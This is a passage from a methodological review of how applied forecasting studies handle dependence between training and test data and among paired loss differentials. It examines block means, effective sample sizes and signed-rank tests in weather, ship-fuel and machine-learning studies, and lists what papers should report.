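Differentials between two very different weather forecasting systems can also be strongly dependent. *GraphCast* (2022) compares an AI weather model with ECMWF's main forecast at 12-hour intervals throughout 2018, using Geer's AR(2) correction. The values of k ranged from 1.21 to 6.75, so the 730 differentials were equivalent to between 16 and 501 independent ones. With a k of 6.75, an uncorrected t-test would reject a true null hypothesis about 77% of the time. The highest values generally occurred at short lead times and high altitudes. Geer also found strong autocorrelation in the stratosphere, where systematic errors dominate, even between nearly identical ECMWF versions.

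*Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) compares the same two systems over 244 forecasts and finds effective sample sizes of 90 to 215. Its inflation factors of 1.13 to 2.72 apply to the variance, so they correspond to 1.06 to 1.65 on Geer's scale. A fixed k of 1.22 suits small changes to ECMWF's own system at medium range, but using it to compare two unrelated systems could leave most of the dependence uncorrected.

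## How applied forecasting studies split and test their data

Few applied researchers can measure how dependent their loss differentials are, as ECMWF did with its noise experiment. Most have to choose a paired unit, such as a single error, a block average or a score for a whole dataset, and argue that these units are independent. Chittamuru and colleagues did this for an icebreaker's fuel use. *YingLong-weather* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of an AI weather model for two regions of North America. *Additive Model Perturbations Scaled by Physical Tendencies for Use in Ensemble Prediction* (Tsyrulnikov, Astakhova and Gayfulin, 2023) compared two ways of adding random disturbances to a weather model. *Sequence Complementor* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested a change to a neural network across several datasets.

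| Study | Split | Gap before the test data | Paired values | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chittamuru and colleagues | last 20% held out | none | 100 block means | signed-rank |
| Xu and colleagues | trained on 2015–2021, tested on 2022 | none | 365 daily forecasts | t-test with a larger standard error |
| Tsyrulnikov and colleagues | two months of forecasts, no trained model | none | 8 weekly scores | t-test and bootstrap |
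| Chen and colleagues | training, validation and test periods | the validation period | about 40 errors from 8 datasets | signed-rank |

### A ship's fuel use, second by second

The fuel models take no past fuel readings as inputs, so they need no gap between the training and hold-out data. Chittamuru and colleagues acknowledge that the ship may have been in nearly the same state just before and just after the split. This similarity can only affect the start of the hold-out set, and a gap as long as a block would remove only one of the 100 block means.

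Dependence within the hold-out set matters far more, because consecutive seconds are almost identical. The researchers calculated the difference in squared error at every second, averaged it within 100 equal, contiguous blocks, and applied the signed-rank test to the averages. They say this "requires only that the 100 block means be approximately independent".

The study compared ridge regression (a penalised linear model), random forest and XGBoost, using three sets of inputs and three ways of tuning the models. This gave 27 tests, and the study adjusted the p-values for that number. Ridge had the lower average loss in all 18 of its comparisons. It beat XGBoost in 62 to 71 blocks per comparison and random forest in 65 to 77, and the largest of the 18 p-values was 0.0058. The 18 results are not independent, because every test uses the same stretch of sailing and the ridge model was the same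 under all three tuning schemes.

### Whether the blocks are long enough

The hold-out set has about 777,000 records, so each block contains about 7,774, or 2.2 hours of steady sailing. The researchers kept only 15% of the raw records, so a block spans about 14 hours of real time on average, but during a long steady passage one block can follow another without a break. The paper gives neither the block length nor the autocorrelation of the block means.

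The table shows how the test would perform on blocks of uninterrupted sailing if d_t were Gaussian and its autocorrelation decayed exponentially.

| Time for the autocorrelation of d_t to fall to 37% | Correlation between neighbouring block means | True size of a 5% signed-rank test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.04 | 6% |
| 1 hour | 0.31 | 13% |
| 6 hours | 0.79 | 43% |

Blocks of this length are adequate if the dependence lasts for minutes, but not if it lasts for hours. It may well last for hours, because sea conditions change slowly and fuel flow clusters around a few levels that probably reflect different engine settings. In the version with both speed measurements, the tree-based models rarely predicted less than 400 litres an hour, although actual use fell to about 230, so they would do badly for as long as the ship ran at low power.

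The number of blocks won gives a rough idea of how much dependence between blocks it would take to make the results non-significant. In the weakest ridge result, 62 wins are 2.4 standard deviations above the expected 50. This result would no longer be significant at the 5% level if each block had a 60% chance of having the same winner as the one before. Runs would then average 2.5 blocks, compared with 2 under independence. The strongest result, 77 wins, would remain significant unless that chance reached 88%, when runs would average almost nine blocks, or about five days. Dependence could therefore plausibly explain the weakest results against XGBoost, but is less likely to explain the strongest ones against random forest.

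The ship's draft, the depth of its hull below the waterline, stayed at 5.995 metres throughout the hold-out set, so all 100 blocks come from a single loading condition. Longer blocks would not change this. Draft was among the three most influential inputs for both tree-based models. Chittamuru and colleagues suggest that more varied data could narrow or reverse the difference between ridge and the tree-based models.

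The results also depend on which fitted model the researchers tested. For random forest, ridge's average advantage calculated from the models' hold-out errors is close to the advantage listed beside the p-values. For XGBoost the two differ widely, with 21,814 against 9,921 squared litres per hour in one case and 484 against 2,959 in another. The researchers may have refitted XGBoost before running the tests. Ridge is ahead on either set of figures, but the block means do not measure this uncertainty about the size of its advantage.

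### Daily weather forecasts with a corrected standard error

Xu and colleagues paired two versions of their model on each day's forecast and took the difference in root-mean-square error over the region. They then applied Geer's inflation factor. The effective sample sizes ranged from about 285 to 365, so the correction raised the standard error by at most 13%.

Such weak dependence is plausible because the comparisons are between closely related models, as in the ECMWF experiments. The published tables compare alternative network designs and ways of handling the edges of the region, but they omit the paper's main comparison, between the AI model and a conventional physics-based one. Dependence could be much stronger in that comparison, as it was between GraphCast and ECMWF's main forecast.

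A correction based on day-to-day autocorrelation can also miss changes from one year to the next. In 24-hour-ahead forecasts of north-south wind in the eastern region, the chosen design beat one alternative with a t-statistic of 7.1 in 2022 and 1.3 in 2023 (effective sample sizes 365 and 355). These results differ by about four standard errors, which would be unlikely if the true advantage, relative to its daily variation, had been the same in both years.

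Relative accuracy may really have changed between the years. Selection may also have favoured 2022, because Xu and colleagues considered that year's test results when they chose the design. A gap at New Year would not have prevented this, since the test data influenced the choice directly. The tables also seem to contain a copying error, because two different alternatives have 2022 results for the western region that are identical to the last digit.

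### Eight weeks treated as independent

Tsyrulnikov and colleagues ran daily forecasts for the area around Sochi in February and March 2014. Each forecast was an ensemble of ten runs with slightly different conditions. The forecasts extended to 48 hours, so those from consecutive days overlapped. The researchers scored each method for each week and took the eight weekly differences between methods. They assumed that dependence fades in less than a week, but they report no check of this assumption.

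Averages from neighbouring weeks can still be correlated, but only weakly unless the daily dependence is strong. If daily differences followed an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5, neighbouring weekly averages would have a correlation of about 0.12. Allowing for this would raise the one-sided t-test's p-value for the main temperature score from 0.02 to about 0.03. With a daily coefficient of 0.8, the weekly correlation would be 0.40 and the p-value about 0.06. The weaker dependence is more likely because both methods used the same weather model and starting conditions.

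A more serious concern is that the researchers also used forecasts from these two months to design their method. They chose which variables to disturb partly to give its ensemble forecasts more spread than those of the established method. They then tested the difference in spread over the same months and found it highly significant. Even if the weekly scores are independent of one another, the design depended on the test period. Testing the finished method on a later winter would have avoided this problem.

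### Signed-rank tests across datasets

Machine-learning researchers often apply the signed-rank test to one average error per dataset. Each dataset then contributes a single difference, so dependence between time points does not invalidate the test. However, the differences must be independent between datasets.

Chen and colleagues tested their method against an existing forecaster, PatchTST, "on all datasets". The main experiment used eight datasets, covering electricity, traffic, weather and exchange rates, with four forecast horizons for each. The paper reports a p-value of 7.47 × 10⁻⁷ for absolute error, but a two-sided test on eight differences, one per dataset, cannot give a p-value below 2/256, or 0.0078.

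The reported rank sum and p-value fit a test on 39 non-zero differences. The researchers probably entered all four horizons and their average for each dataset, which gives 40 differences, one of them presumably a tie. The average adds no information to the four values, and errors at different horizons come from the same model design and test period.

Comparing only the average for each dataset gives a p-value of 0.0078, because the new method had the lower absolute error on all eight. But the eight datasets come from only six separate sources. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain hourly and 15-minute readings from the same electrical transformer, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 contain readings from another. Counting each transformer once raises the p-value to 2/64, or 0.031. The result is still significant at the 5% level, but the evidence is far weaker than it appears from the published figure.

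These datasets also show that a long gap between training and test data does not stop the test forecasts from overlapping. In the hourly transformer data, the validation period separates the training and test data by about four months. The test period is also about four months long, and its forecasts start one hour apart. At the longest horizon, 720 hours, neighbouring forecasts share 719 of their 720 target hours, and only four forecasts fit in the test period without overlapping. A paired test that uses every forecast from one of these datasets would have to account for this overlap.

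### Gap settings in software

In scikit-learn's TimeSeriesSplit, the gap setting removes a chosen number of rows from the end of each training set. The default is zero. If each row represents one forecast origin, a gap of zero is correct for one-step forecasts, but forecasts h steps ahead need a gap of at least h − 1 rows.

The gap setting counts rows, not hours or days. In the filtered ship data, 3,600 rows could cover one hour or several days. If a table has 250 rows per day, one for each share, a gap of five rows covers only a small part of one day's data. The user therefore has to check the dates on both sides of the split.

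The tscv package adds three cross-validation tools and a function for single splits, all with gaps. Its documentation recommends gaps because wider ones leave "less train-test dependence", but this reduction does not justify a sign test or a signed-rank test on the results. With either package, the user must separately choose which test forecasts to keep, or how to average them, and then check the differentials for dependence.

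### What a paper should report

To judge whether the test data are independent of the training data, a reader needs:

- the dates on which the training, validation and test periods begin and end, and the length of any gap in units of time;
- the forecast horizon, the number of lagged inputs, and when the researchers refitted the models;
- every earlier use of the test period, including for choosing a design or its settings.

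To judge whether the paired values are independent of one another, a reader needs:

- the paired unit, the number of units, and how much real time each one covers;
- the autocorrelation of the paired values at several lags, with standard errors, and that of their signs if the researchers used a sign test;
- the same test with longer blocks or wider spacing;
- for tests across datasets, which datasets share a source, and the p-value with one difference per source.

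Most of these items take a sentence each, and the differentials would let readers run the checks. In the ship study, for example, the researchers could repeat the test with 20 blocks, each covering about three days of real time. A sign test on these blocks would still reject equal accuracy at the 5% level if one model was more accurate in at least 15 of them.
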